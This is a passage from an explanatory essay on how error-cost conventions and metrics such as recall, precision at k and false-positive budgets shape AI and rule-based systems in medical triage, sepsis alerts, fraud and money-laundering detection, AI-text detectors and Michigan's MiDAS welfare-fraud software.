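| Monitor at home | 4 | 128 | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 4 | 128 | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 5 | 160 | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Emergency department now | 2 | 64 | 51.6% | – |

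The 52% figure, which drew most of the attention, rests on two scenarios: an asthma attack that an inhaler has only partly relieved, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 misses. In the published peer review, one referee objected that the 16 versions of each vignette mostly produced the same triage level, so the system had not really faced 960 separate tests.

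The same referee had earlier pointed out that only four vignettes clearly called for the emergency department. Ramaswamy and colleagues responded by adding four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses to these cases. Pooling the two sets would give an under-triage rate of 17%, but that number also means little, because the researchers chose the mix of cases and ran the second set more than two weeks later, possibly on a different version of the product. The more useful finding is that ChatGPT Health recognised emergencies with classic symptoms but often missed those whose urgency depended on how the illness was likely to develop. In the asthma case, its explanations mentioned early signs of respiratory failure but cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

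The over-triage figure also comes from only four scenarios, and it depends heavily on what the patient reports. ChatGPT Health over-triaged 95% of the home-care cases without objective data and 34% of those with it. Although the system is known for missing emergencies, it over-triaged almost three times as often as it under-triaged across the 480 responses with a single right answer (119 against 43).

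No single cost ratio explains this pattern. If the model were only avoiding missed emergencies, it would have sent the asthma patient to hospital as readily as it sent people with harmless complaints to a doctor. Ramaswamy and colleagues describe answers that tended towards the middle of the scale, and suggest that extreme cases may be scarce in the training data. The model's stated confidence can't easily be used to correct these errors, because it did not predict which answers were right once the researchers adjusted for vignette difficulty.

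### OpenEvidence and "the safe side"

Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, gave the same 960 prompts to OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians that retrieves medical literature before it answers. It under-triaged the case in 8 of its 64 emergency responses (12.5%), and all eight were for vignettes without objective data. It over-triaged 68.0% of the home-care cases for which it gave a triage level.

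Calling this "the safe side" assumes that over-triage does little harm. That is hard to judge from the 68% figure, which counts a suggestion to see a doctor in a few weeks and an instruction to go to the emergency department now as the same mistake. The first leads to an unneeded appointment, while the second may take up a day, result in a large bill and delay care for somebody sicker.

The trade-off also depends on how common emergencies are. The clear-cut part of the test had two home-care prompts for every emergency. If instead 10 of every 1,000 people asking for advice had an emergency and the rest could stay at home, OpenEvidence, at the same error rates, would tell about 9 of the 10 to go to hospital and 673 others to get more care than they need. This is better than telling everyone to stay at home if missing an emergency is worse than about 77 needless upgrades. Many people would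 accept that ratio if most upgrades meant a routine appointment, but far fewer would if most meant an ambulance.

The phrase also doesn't specify who reads the answer. The same error rates would be less safe for a patient at home at night than for a physician using OpenEvidence, because the physician can overrule the answer and the patient has no such second check.

On this test, OpenEvidence avoided misses mostly by telling the cases apart better, rather than by leaning much further towards caution. Its under-triage rate was 39 percentage points lower than ChatGPT Health's, while its over-triage rate was only about three points higher. The comparison is loose because it rests on the same two emergency scenarios and on earlier results for ChatGPT Health. OpenEvidence also declined to give a triage level in 65 responses, all to less urgent cases without objective data.

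### How much depends on the answer format

Ramaswamy and colleagues told ChatGPT Health to pick one letter from A to D, to use only the information in the message, and to choose even if it would normally ask a question first. The referee doubted that patients use chatbots this way. The researchers replied that they chose the format because it makes answers easy to score consistently, and they listed it as a limitation.

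Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of answer format in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They began with 17 scenarios of their own, including an asthma attack that they gave to five models 25 times in each format. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency department when it had to pick a letter, but it recommended emergency care all 25 times when it could answer freely. The number of emergency recommendations rose from 4 to 25 for GPT-5.2 and from 6 to 25 for Gemini 3 Flash, while two Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats. An earlier version of the paper concluded from such results that the format, not the models' ability, caused the failures.

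The current version narrows that claim, because a second experiment came out the other way. This time the researchers used the 60 original vignettes, in the version without added complications, and tried four formats on six models:

| Format | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, one letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free answer | 80.6% | 35.4% |
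| Rewritten as a patient would put it, free answer | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient would put it, one letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Here free answers raised the under-triage rate, so forcing a choice cannot explain missed emergencies in general. Much of the difference comes from fitting written advice onto a four-level scale. Every free answer that counted as a miss was graded "within 24–48 hours". For the diabetic patient without laboratory results, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones at once, seeing someone the same day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high. The scale has no level for "today". Two language models graded the answers and were told to score the main recommendation and ignore the contingencies. They placed such answers in the 24–48 hour category. A physician who audited a sample gave its two same-day answers the same grade,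 and considered the advice appropriate and safe. The choice of how to round is itself a small error-cost convention, because a grader who rounded "today" up to "now" would have recorded far fewer misses and, on other vignettes, more false alarms.

A test with a single message also ends the conversation before the patient can reply, as they would in ordinary use. About 60% of the free answers gave advice that depended on something the patient still had to check or report, and 37% asked the patient a question.

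In these experiments, the same four vignettes produced miss rates from 17% to 50% depending on the format, so the 52% is a poor estimate of how often patients would get dangerous advice. The results do not show that ChatGPT Health is safe, however. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test the product because it was unavailable in their region. The asthma vignette without objective data also produced mostly under-triage in every format, although the auditing physician disagreed with the official view that the case needed an emergency department.

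Chatbots also under-triage when they don't have to answer with a letter. For *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) put 150 questions about breathing and lung problems to three chatbots in July 2026. The chatbots answered freely, and respiratory physicians graded the answers on a scale that includes same-day care. Of the 50 high-risk questions, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%.

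The main outcome in Xiao and colleagues' study was the share of "clinically acceptable" answers. An answer qualified if it met standards of accuracy and safety and did not recommend less urgent care than the physicians considered acceptable. There was no matching rule against recommending more urgent care, so a chatbot that sent every patient to the emergency department could never fail the triage part of this measure. The researchers recorded over-triage separately and warned that such a chatbot would look safe but be of little use. However, ranking models by the main outcome alone would not reveal this problem.

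### Which way systems err with real patients

In vignette studies, the researcher decides how many cases are emergencies. Studies of real patients avoid that problem, but most treat a clinician's triage decision as the correct answer.

Aygun, Imdat and Dalgic (2026), in *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, studied 1,505 children who came to an Istanbul emergency department over a month. Nurses, ChatGPT 4o and Grok 3 each assigned every child a level on the five-level Emergency Severity Index, and the researchers compared these with paediatric specialists' levels. The specialists put 129 children in the second most urgent group, which the researchers call critical, and none in the most urgent.

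| | Critical children recognised, of 129 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 48 | 1 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 107 | 27 |
| Grok 3 | 126 | 213 |

ChatGPT 4o recognised 59 more critical children than the nurses did, with 26 more false alarms. Only someone who thought a false alarm more than twice as bad as a miss would prefer the nurses' decisions, and no emergency department holds that view. Grok 3 recognised 19 more critical children than ChatGPT 4o, with 186 more false alarms, so choosing it makes sense if a miss is worse than about 10 false alarms. A hospital could reasonably choose Grok 3 if it has spare beds and ChatGPT 4o if it is crowded.

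Aygun and colleagues suggest that Grok 3's caution came from human feedback during training that rewarded safe-seeming answers. They did not test this, and the developer's choice of data or other parts of the training could equally explain it. Grok 3's caution was also uneven. It over-triaged 36.3% of all the children but under-triaged 16.6%, slightly more than ChatGPT 4o did.

The largest of these studies, *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026), covers 39,375 visits to a university hospital in Thessaloniki. The researchers gave seven language models each patient's age, symptoms and recorded vital signs, then compared the models' answers with the emergency physicians' decisions. All seven models rated patients as more urgent on average than the physicians did, by amounts ranging from 0.15 of a triage level for GPT-5 Instant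 to 0.74 for Grok 4.0.

A small average error can hide large errors in opposite directions. GPT-5 Instant had the smallest average bias in its urgency ratings, but also the worst agreement with physicians when large disagreements counted for more than small ones. Its bias also changed with the question, and it identified fewer than a quarter of the patients whom physicians admitted to hospital. A deployer therefore can't assume that a model that over-triages on urgency will also be cautious about sending people home. Qwen 3 strongly favoured admission, with a recall of about 79% and a false-positive rate of about 43%, compared with about 75% and 24% for Claude Sonnet 4. If a quarter of patients need admission, Qwen 3 would recommend around 14 more needless admissions than Claude for each additional missed admission it avoids.

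There is little evidence from real use in primary care. In *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026) found four prospective studies with actual patients up to November 2025. All four tested tools that follow fixed rules and use no machine learning or language models. None followed patients to see whether they came to harm.

The definition of a metric can determine which errors count. The Finnish symptom checker Omaolo gave "safe" advice to 97.6% of 877 patients, but it matched the nurse's triage level for only 53.7%. The safe category included every over-triaged patient and most of the under-triaged ones, so sending all 877 to the emergency department would have scored 100%.

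The table below compares systems for which both rates are available as a share of all cases. The ChatGPT Health figures are for vignettes with one right answer.

| System | Under-triaged | Over-triaged | Errs more towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | 9.0% | 24.8% | Over-triage |
| Grok 3, children | 16.6% | 36.3% | Over-triage |
| Omaolo, Finland | 17.2% | 29% | Over-triage |
| ChatGPT 4o, children | 14.8% | 9.1% | Under-triage |
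| "Should I see a doctor?" app, Netherlands | 11% | 8% | Under-triage, slightly |
| Nurses, children | 34.5% | 12.4% | Under-triage |

Over-triage is common among these systems, as might be expected where clinicians worry most about missed cases, but it is far from universal. The nurses under-triaged the most, even though they work under the sensitivity-first convention every day. Because the rows come from different patients and different scales, the direction of error within each row is more reliable than any comparison between rows.

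### Sepsis alerts and alert fatigue

Triage happens once, when a patient arrives, but many hospitals also run software that monitors patients throughout their stay and alerts staff when one seems to be deteriorating. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a common target because early antibiotics save lives, so developers have good reason to favour recall.

The best-known evaluation, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), examined a model that Epic, a large supplier of medical-record software, had sold to hundreds of US hospitals. The evaluation covered 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At a threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model would have raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%), catching 843 of the sepsis cases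 and missing 1,709.

That is about seven false alarms for each case caught, which would be acceptable if each catch saved a life. But doctors had already recognised many of these patients, and an alert is of little use when the doctor already knows, however serious the illness. Only 183 of the patients the model identified had not received antibiotics in time, so staff would have had to look into about 38 flagged stays to find one patient whom the alert might have helped.

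False alarms also cause harm that grows with their number. Staff who see many of them start to dismiss alerts quickly or ignore them, including the true ones, which is known as alert fatigue. Wong and colleagues counted alerts but did not observe how staff would have reacted to them. Still, alert fatigue can cancel the benefit of a sensitive system. In the earlier example, System A flags 95 true cases and 990 harmless ones, while System B flags 60 and 50. If staff act on every flag from System B but on only 60% of the flags from System A, they act on 60 true cases with System B and 57 with System A, so more patients are missed with System A despite its higher recall.

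This violates the threshold formula's assumption that each false alarm has a fixed cost. When repeated false alarms make staff less likely to answer the next true one, the cost of each false alarm includes the increased risk of a miss. A cost ratio that was right for a few alerts a day can therefore be wrong when staff receive fifty.

Epic revised the model in 2022 and began advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Kamran and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), looked only at scores that Epic's original model had produced before doctors showed any suspicion of sepsis, for instance by ordering a blood culture. Those scores ranked patients little or no better than chance. Much of the model's apparent accuracy had come from signs in the records that doctors already suspected sepsis. Lowering the threshold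 of such a model produces more alerts but little additional early warning.

Estimates for newer triage models look better, but they are only projections. Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, reviewed 27 studies and projected that AI-assisted triage in an emergency department would lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false escalations per 10,000 visits. That is about one to ten false escalations per miss avoided, depending on how the ranges are paired, which most emergency departments would accept. The projection depends on assumed thresholds and prevalence, and they caution that the high AUCs in the literature do not show how well a model performs at the threshold a hospital would use.

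### More recall without more false alarms

A system that separates true cases from harmless ones more accurately can raise recall without the extra false alarms that a lower threshold brings. ChatGPT 4o came close to this in the paediatric study. It more than doubled the nurses' recall, with 26 extra false alarms among the 1,376 children who were not critically ill.

Another way to avoid the trade-off is to delay the decision in uncertain cases. Bontrup (2026), in *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, tested models that give a probability for each triage level, using 10,000 real cases and 233 synthetic ones. Given only a patient's basic details, main complaint, risk factors and answers about warning signs, the best model could classify about half of users as emergencies or non-emergencies at a 5% error margin. The other half would continue answering questions.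 Bontrup recommends choosing the margin separately for each setting, which lets deployers weigh the errors openly instead of inheriting an idea of what is safe.

The strongest evidence comes from breast-cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in much of Europe. In the other, radiologists used an AI system that helped decide which images needed a second reader and marked suspicious areas. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI-supported group and 73.8% in the standard group, with no more false alarms.

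On those two measures, the AI-supported reading is better however many needless recalls a missed cancer is judged to be worth. The trial's evidence on later harm is weaker. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some of the additional cancers detected might never have made the woman ill, and treating those does harm that the false-alarm rate does not include.

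## Precision-first fraud flagging

Card-fraud teams try to limit false alarms because investigators can check only a small number of alerts each day, and a customer may stop using a card that the bank has wrongly declined. Teams therefore often choose systems by the share of flags that are correct, or require that systems flag very few legitimate payments.

The harm a false alarm does depends on when it happens. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a system modelled on one that their industrial partner uses every day. When someone tries to pay, the terminal checks details such as the PIN and the balance, and then simple if-then rules block payments that look clearly fraudulent. A false alarm here turns away an honest customer, so the rules have to be very precise. The bank authorises everything else. A statistical model then scores the authorised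 payments, and investigators phone the holders of the most suspicious cards, so a false alarm at this stage leads to an unnecessary phone call. Blocked payments get no such second check, and some welfare-fraud systems also lacked one, treating a flag as the final decision.

Investigators can check only a small fraction of payments. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues assume that they can check 100 cards a day, while one of the datasets used in the study averages about 185,000 online payments a day, about 440 of them fraudulent. Investigators who get too many false alarms may start ignoring alerts, as hospital staff do with sepsis warnings.

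### What a declined customer costs

Some widely repeated figures come from *False-Positive Card Declines Push Consumers to Abandon Issuers and Merchants* (2015), by the research firm Javelin. It estimated that 15% of US cardholders had a payment wrongly declined in the past year, for a total of almost $118 billion. Of those cardholders, 39% said they had abandoned the card. According to Digital Transactions' *Lost Sales From Unfounded Rejections Dwarfs Actual Fraud Losses, Report Says*, the same research put actual card fraud at only $9 billion. But it also found that 45% of defrauded customers stop using their card, so missed fraud seems to drive customers away at least as often as false declines do.

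Other estimates of the gap are much larger. A vendor quoted in Crowdfund Insider's *False Declines Costing Merchants More than Fraud, Report Claims* (2025) says that fraud filters can block 75 times more legitimate revenue than fraud. PNC's *payment optimization in the digital era* puts false declines at nearly 70 times fraud losses, but that figure includes payments that fail because of outdated card details, which a better fraud detector would not fix.

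These multiples compare totals rather than the cost of each mistake, so they depend on how often each mistake happens as well as how bad it is. PYMNTS's *The Truth About False Positives’ 3X Factor* reports that 15% of cardholders had a payment wrongly declined, compared with 4.42% who were defrauded. Per affected cardholder, the amount declined was therefore about four times the amount lost to fraud, rather than 13 times. Even a factor of four overstates the immediate harm. When a bank declines a $100 sale, the shop keeps the goods and the customer may pay another way, whereas a $100 fraud usually costs somebody close to $100. The case for treating a false decline as worse than a missed fraud must depend on lost future business, which is much harder to measure.

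### Precision at k and false-positive budgets

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues propose judging a system by precision at k, the share of frauds among the k highest-scoring payments. They set k to the number of alerts investigators can check in a day. They prefer a version that counts cards instead of payments, because an investigator who phones a cardholder checks all of that card's recent payments at once.

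The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Precision top-k metrics* gives an example from simulated data. On the first day of the test week there were 55 frauds, and 26 of the 100 highest-scoring payments were fraudulent. Precision at 100 was therefore 26%, and even a perfect system could have reached only 55%. On the last day there were 41 frauds, and the system caught 19 of them. Precision fell to 19%, although the system caught almost the same share of frauds on both days (47% and 46%). Dal Pozzolo and colleagues correct for this by dividing precision by the highest value possible that day.

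On any one day, k and the number of frauds are the same for every system, so precision at k and recall at k rank systems identically. Both metrics are sensible for deciding which payments to check first, but they don't help a team decide how many are worth checking. If a team checks 100 alerts a day and the last has a 5% chance of being fraud, the team is acting as if a miss were at least 19 times as bad as a false alarm. On a day with more fraud, the same team may leave payments with a 40% chance of being fraud unchecked. Hiring another investigator also changes the implied ratio, even if the team still thinks fraud is just as bad.

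A false-positive budget limits the share of honest payments a system may flag. Developers set the threshold to meet that limit, usually on past data, and then measure how much fraud the system catches. Srivastava and Paul (2026), in *Agentic Commerce Bench*, took this approach with fraud against AI agents that spend money for users. They set thresholds using only honest traffic, with a budget of 10% for payments sent to review. The system flagged 6.5% of honest sessions but did no better than chance on eight of the 20 kinds of fraud. It caught only 3% of cases in which a genuine seller charged 15% to 70% above the quoted price, because honest prices often move that much too.

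Their results also show why a budget should apply to the whole system. When they gave each of seven detectors its own 10% budget, the combined system sent 47% of sessions to review. Human review would be hard to justify for most of these payments anyway, because one review costs 143 times the median payment of $0.007.

A budget and precision at k both let a team avoid estimating the cost of missed fraud. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Summary* describes such costs as "complex, if not impossible, to determine". Dal Pozzolo and colleagues object to cost-based training because developers often set the cost of a missed fraud in proportion to the size of the payment, which pushes the model towards false alerts when investigators need precise alerts.

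### A budget and a price that disagree

Bourla (2026), in *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces*, applied both a false-alarm budget and an explicit cost ratio to one system. The test set had 118,108 online payments, of which 4,064 were fraudulent. The budget was 0.15% of honest payments, and the system flagged slightly more than that in the test (0.167%). The cost ratio (FN:FP) was 1:13, which treats a false alarm as 13 times as costly as a missed fraud, on the grounds that wrongly declining a customer can lose a great deal of future business.

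| | Threshold set by the budget | Threshold set by the price | Flagging nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 1,141 | 230 | 0 |
| Frauds missed | 2,923 | 3,834 | 4,064 |
| False alarms | 190 | 11 | 0 |
| Precision | 85.7% | 95.4% | – |
| Recall | 28.1% | 5.7% | 0% |
| Cost at 1:13 | 5,393 | 3,977 | 4,064 |
| Cost at 1:1 | 3,113 | 3,845 | 4,064 |

With the threshold set by the budget, the 190 false alarms cost 13 × 190 = 2,470 and the misses add 2,923, for a total of 5,393. Flagging nothing would cost less (4,064), because at a cost ratio of 1:13 a payment is worth flagging only if its chance of fraud is above 13/14, or 92.9%, and only 85.7% of these flags were correct.

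People would call both thresholds precision-first, but the looser one catches five times as much fraud. It catches 911 more frauds than the stricter one and adds 179 false alarms, so it is better unless a false alarm is worse than about five missed frauds. The budget doesn't help anyone decide whether a false alarm is that bad.

The weight of 13 on false alarms has problems too. The threshold chosen to suit it reduces the total cost by only 2% compared with flagging nothing, so a bank that accepted the weight would have little reason to run the system. Bourla attributes the weight to a 2024 report by the Merchant Risk Council, a trade body. It is also the ratio between Javelin's $118 billion and $9 billion. I can't establish a link between the two, but if the weight did come from a comparison of totals like Javelin's, it doesn't give the relative cost of individual mistakes. The weight also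 rests on the assumption that the bank declines flagged payments. If the bank phones the customer instead, a false alarm costs far less and the looser threshold is probably better.

The budget would also give much lower precision on ordinary card traffic. In Bourla's test set, 3.4% of payments were fraudulent, compared with about 0.24% in the larger of Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' datasets. At the same recall and false-positive rate, that lower prevalence would reduce the system's precision from 86% to about 29%. Most flags would then be wrong, even if a team had chosen the budget to make them trustworthy.

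### Counting money instead of payments

Bourla's cost function treats a missed $5 fraud and a missed $5,000 fraud as equally bad. *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (Wu, 2026) counted dollars instead, using the same data source and a test set with the same numbers of payments and frauds. The model first flagged the 1% of payments with the highest fraud scores. Wu then multiplied each score by the payment amount and again flagged the top 1%.

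| Payments ranked by | Share of fraudulent dollars caught | Share of flagged dollars that were fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud score | 18.8% | 89% |
| Fraud score × amount | 38.4% | 33% |

Both cases used the same model and the same number of alerts. Taking the amount into account doubled the money caught, but two-thirds of the flagged money belonged to honest customers. Multiplying by the square root of the amount was a compromise that caught 33.5% of the fraudulent dollars and reduced ranking quality less.

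Giving every fraud extra weight during training, a common way to handle rare cases, lowered the share of fraudulent dollars caught to 15.5%. Weighting each fraud by its amount raised that share to 24.2%, still far below the result from reordering the alerts afterwards.

Whether the reordering helps depends on what happens after a flag. An investigator can check a $5,000 payment about as quickly as a $5 one, so for phone calls it makes sense to put large payments first. It makes less sense for automatic declines, because customers may mind more when a bank blocks a large purchase. In Javelin's research, 40% of wrongly declined cardholders said the purchase was for $250 or more.

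### Money laundering and the opposite convention

Fraud detection is hard to reconcile with the idea that each field has one convention. *Choosing and Aligning Metrics* (2026), a teaching text, treats missed fraud as the critical error and recall as the main metric, grouping fraud detection with medical screening. It recommends precision for spam filters. Someone who learned from this text and then joined a card-fraud team would have to switch from prioritizing recall to prioritizing precision.

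Banks also screen payments for money laundering, and there they are under pressure to flag more. The law requires them to report suspicious transactions and sets penalties for violations, while a false alert mostly takes up staff time. Nahimana and Gaba (2026), in *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money*, write that the false-positive rates of rule-based monitoring are often reported to exceed 90–95%. They appear to mean the share of alerts that are false, so at most one alert in ten or twenty would be genuine. The figure is second-hand and does not come from a regulator.

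Nahimana and Gaba wanted a system whose alerts Rwandan investigators could keep up with. They trained several models on synthetic transactions and set each model's threshold so that about 90% of its alerts would be correct. The test data contained 1,425,678 transactions, 1,697 of which were laundering. LightGBM, their best single model, combines many decision trees, and the last system in the table combines the scores of six models. The figures for LightGBM's top 1% and top 5% are derived from the recall they report.

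| System | Alerts | Laundering found | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional rules | 152,464 | 525 | 0.3% | 30.9% |
| LightGBM, top 5% of scores | about 71,300 | about 580 | 0.8% | 34.2% |
| LightGBM, top 1% of scores | about 14,300 | about 236 | 1.7% | 13.9% |
| LightGBM, precision near 90% | 72 | 64 | 88.9% | 3.8% |
| Random forest, precision near 90% | 63 | 56 | 88.9% | 3.3% |
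| Logistic regression, precision near 90% | 6 | 6 | 100% | 0.35% |
| Combined models, precision near 90% | 65 | 59 | 90.8% | 3.5% |

At the high-precision threshold, every model missed more than 96% of the laundering. This is partly because the models are weak, but the precision target also matters a great deal. LightGBM's top 5% includes more laundering than the conventional rules find and produces fewer than half as many alerts.

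Going from 72 alerts to the top 1% would find about 172 more cases, with roughly 80 false alerts for each. Nahimana and Gaba's workload estimates assume 20 minutes per alert, so each extra case would take about 27 hours. That could be well worth it for a large laundering network and a waste of time for a small transfer, but a target of 90% precision rules it out in both cases. Nahimana and Gaba would use the strictest threshold only for urgent escalation and give transactions with lower scores a lighter check, so the 3.8% is the recall of their top tier, not of the whole process.

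In a simulation of instant payments in Germany, *KONTOGRAPH* (Abolfadl, 2026) set the threshold for flagging payments by cost, with €35 for investigating an alert and €12 for inconveniencing the customer. The best threshold was a score of about 0.0004. If the scores are calibrated, this means flagging any payment with at least a 1 in 2,500 chance of being criminal, whereas Bourla's price requires a chance of at least 92.9%.

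Abolfadl's first cost model counted each catch as income, and the optimiser then ranked catching 2.7% of the known crimes above catching 97%. Abolfadl concludes that an optimiser whose best solution is to catch nothing usually has the wrong objective. By that standard, the 1:13 ratio is also suspect.

### Language models that flag nearly everything

Language models without special training for the task can be far from precision-first on money-laundering data. *AMLworld-Compact* (Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on written descriptions of synthetic transactions and the accounts around them. One test set had 1,251 illicit transactions and twice as many harmless ones. The paper's "over-prediction ratio" is the number of transactions a model flagged divided by the number of illicit transactions in the set, so a ratio of 3 here meant that the model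 flagged every transaction.

The ratios ranged from 1.71 to 3.00. Without worked examples in the prompt, six of the seven models scored between 2.94 and 3.00. The seventh scored lower at least partly because its prompts were often too long for it to answer, and the researchers counted a missing answer as "harmless". A pair of conventional models had 84.8% precision and 56.8% recall on the same transactions.

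This failure is worse than the small test set suggests. A third of the test cases are illicit, so flagging everything gives an F1 of 50%, and most of the language models scored close to that. In the full data only 0.12% of transactions are illicit, so flagging everything gives an F1 of about 0.25%. Nitarach and colleagues estimate that the language models would do about as badly there. Around one flag in 800 would be correct, roughly the same rate as picking transactions at random.

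The prompts were partly to blame because they did not mark which transaction the model was supposed to judge, and in 324 of the 3,753 cases the description left that transaction out. Even when the description included it, the models flagged most harmless transactions. The experiment is evidence against using these models and prompts to screen payments, but it is weak evidence about how well language models can reason about laundering. It also gives no reason to blame a recall-weighted metric, since nobody had tuned these models to find laundering.

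### Misses that nobody sees

A precision-first system typically raises few flags, and investigators come to trust them because most are correct. When investigators phone a cardholder about a flag, they learn whether it was right, so the team soon has a good estimate of precision. But they learn about a fraud the system missed only if the cardholder notices it and complains.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues explain that when a payment that nobody has investigated goes long enough without a complaint, the bank treats it as honest and adds it to the training data. An unnoticed fraud therefore doesn't reduce measured recall, and the next model is trained to treat similar payments as honest.

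Misses are probably even harder to see in money laundering. A cardholder may spot a strange payment on a statement, but launderers often move money between accounts they control, so nobody complains. Real banks can't measure how much they overlook, but Abolfadl could, because the simulation recorded which payments were criminal. A criminal payment got a confirmed label only if an older set of rules flagged it and an investigator agreed, which happened to 14.5% of criminal payments. Any payment the old rules had never flagged was recorded as legitimate.

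This makes high recall figures hard to interpret. Limited to 200 alerts a day, Abolfadl's best model caught 40 of the 44 confirmed cases in the test data, a recall of 91%. But those 44 were all crimes that the old rules could detect. The model's recall on other criminal payments could be much lower, and a bank with real data would have no way of knowing.

The obvious remedy is to investigate a random sample of unflagged payments, but this takes a lot of work when fraud is rare. If one unflagged payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a team that checks 100 payments a day would take about ten days to find one missed fraud. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues expect investigators to ignore such requests, because each check takes time away from a payment that is much more likely to be fraud. A team needs such a sample more when its recall is low, but it has little incentive to collect one if it judges itself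 by precision.

### Detectors of AI-written text

Teachers who use software to detect AI-written essays also have reason to limit false alarms, since a flag can lead to an accusation of cheating. But as with card payments, most flags can still be wrong if true cases are rare. Suppose a detector flags 40% of AI-written essays and 1% of student-written ones. If AI wrote 200 of 1,000 essays, the detector flags 80 of those and eight student-written essays, so 91% of its flags are correct. If AI wrote only 20, the detector flags eight of those and about ten student-written essays, so more than half of its flags are wrong.

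These flags are also harder to check than card alerts. A cardholder usually knows whether they made a payment and has no reason to lie about it. A teacher who questions a student is likely to hear a denial whether or not the student cheated. Looking at drafts and discussing the essay with the student can help, but a teacher who believes the detector is almost never wrong may not do either. Misses are even less likely to be discovered. In the first example, 120 AI-written essays get ordinary marks, and no one has reason to recheck them.

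## When an error-cost convention is justified

Error-cost conventions work well under certain conditions, which people in the field seldom need to think about because their usual work meets them. For example, if a teacher borrows a fraud team's low false-positive rate, the teacher's flags will be as reliable as the fraud team's only if cheating is common enough.

### The case for following one

There are good reasons to adopt a field's convention instead of inventing a ratio. A convention can preserve what a field has learned from its mistakes. Unlike a software team new to medicine, the panel behind the US trauma targets had read the research on what happens to badly injured people who go to ordinary hospitals. With a convention, teams also don't each have to decide how many needless ambulance journeys are as bad as a death. Most teams would do that badly, and a vendor whose model misses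 many cases would be tempted to choose a ratio that makes the model look better.

Shared targets make systems easier to compare. For example, two hospitals that both aim for 95% recall can compare their false alarms. A published target also gives patients, courts and regulators something definite to object to.

Perhaps the best-known error-cost convention comes from criminal law. In the 1760s the English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If acquitting a guilty person is a miss and convicting an innocent one is a false alarm, the cost ratio of misses to false alarms is 1:10, and a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above about 91%. Nobody derived the ten from data, and courts don't calculate with it. But it makes clear that courts should favor acquittal when in doubt, and a defendant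 can invoke it.

These arguments apply to a new system only if its circumstances resemble those in which the field adopted its convention. Someone has to check the flags before they do harm, and have enough time to do it properly. True cases need to be about as common as they were in the original setting, and false positives need to be reversible. The people who set the error-cost ratio should answer to the people who bear the consequences of the errors. Two government systems for recovering welfare payments, in Michigan and Australia, show what happens when these conditions are not met.

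### How a flag became a verdict in Michigan

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using software called MiDAS to look for fraudulent benefit claims. It followed fixed rules and did not learn from data. *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how MiDAS worked, based on pretrial evidence. The software compared benefit claims with the wages employers reported each quarter. If an employer gave no weekly breakdown, it spread the wages evenly over 13 weeks. Someone who worked in January and lost the job in February therefore appeared to have earned wages until the end of March.

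MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire, applied if-then rules to the answers, and issued a finding and a demand for money. The agency could collect by seizing tax refunds and garnishing wages. Staff could carry out any step except generating the questionnaire, but when they decided a case, they used the same rules.

Fraud requires intent under Michigan law, but the rules had no way to detect it. Claimants who didn't reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post were found to have committed deliberate fraud, as were those who denied intent but ticked "I needed the money". Many people may never have seen the questions, because the emails told them only to check their online accounts and did not mention fraud.

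The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that the agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings the computer had resolved and 44% of the 22,589 that had gone to an investigator. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports a figure of 93%, which comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases.

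If every reversal was a false alarm, the computer's precision was 15%. In that case, issuing the findings was better than issuing none only if missing a fraud was at least 5.7 times as bad as falsely accusing someone. The true precision may have been higher, because a reversal often meant only that the agency lacked evidence. Reviewers overturned every finding that was based on a claimant's failure to respond. They also reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

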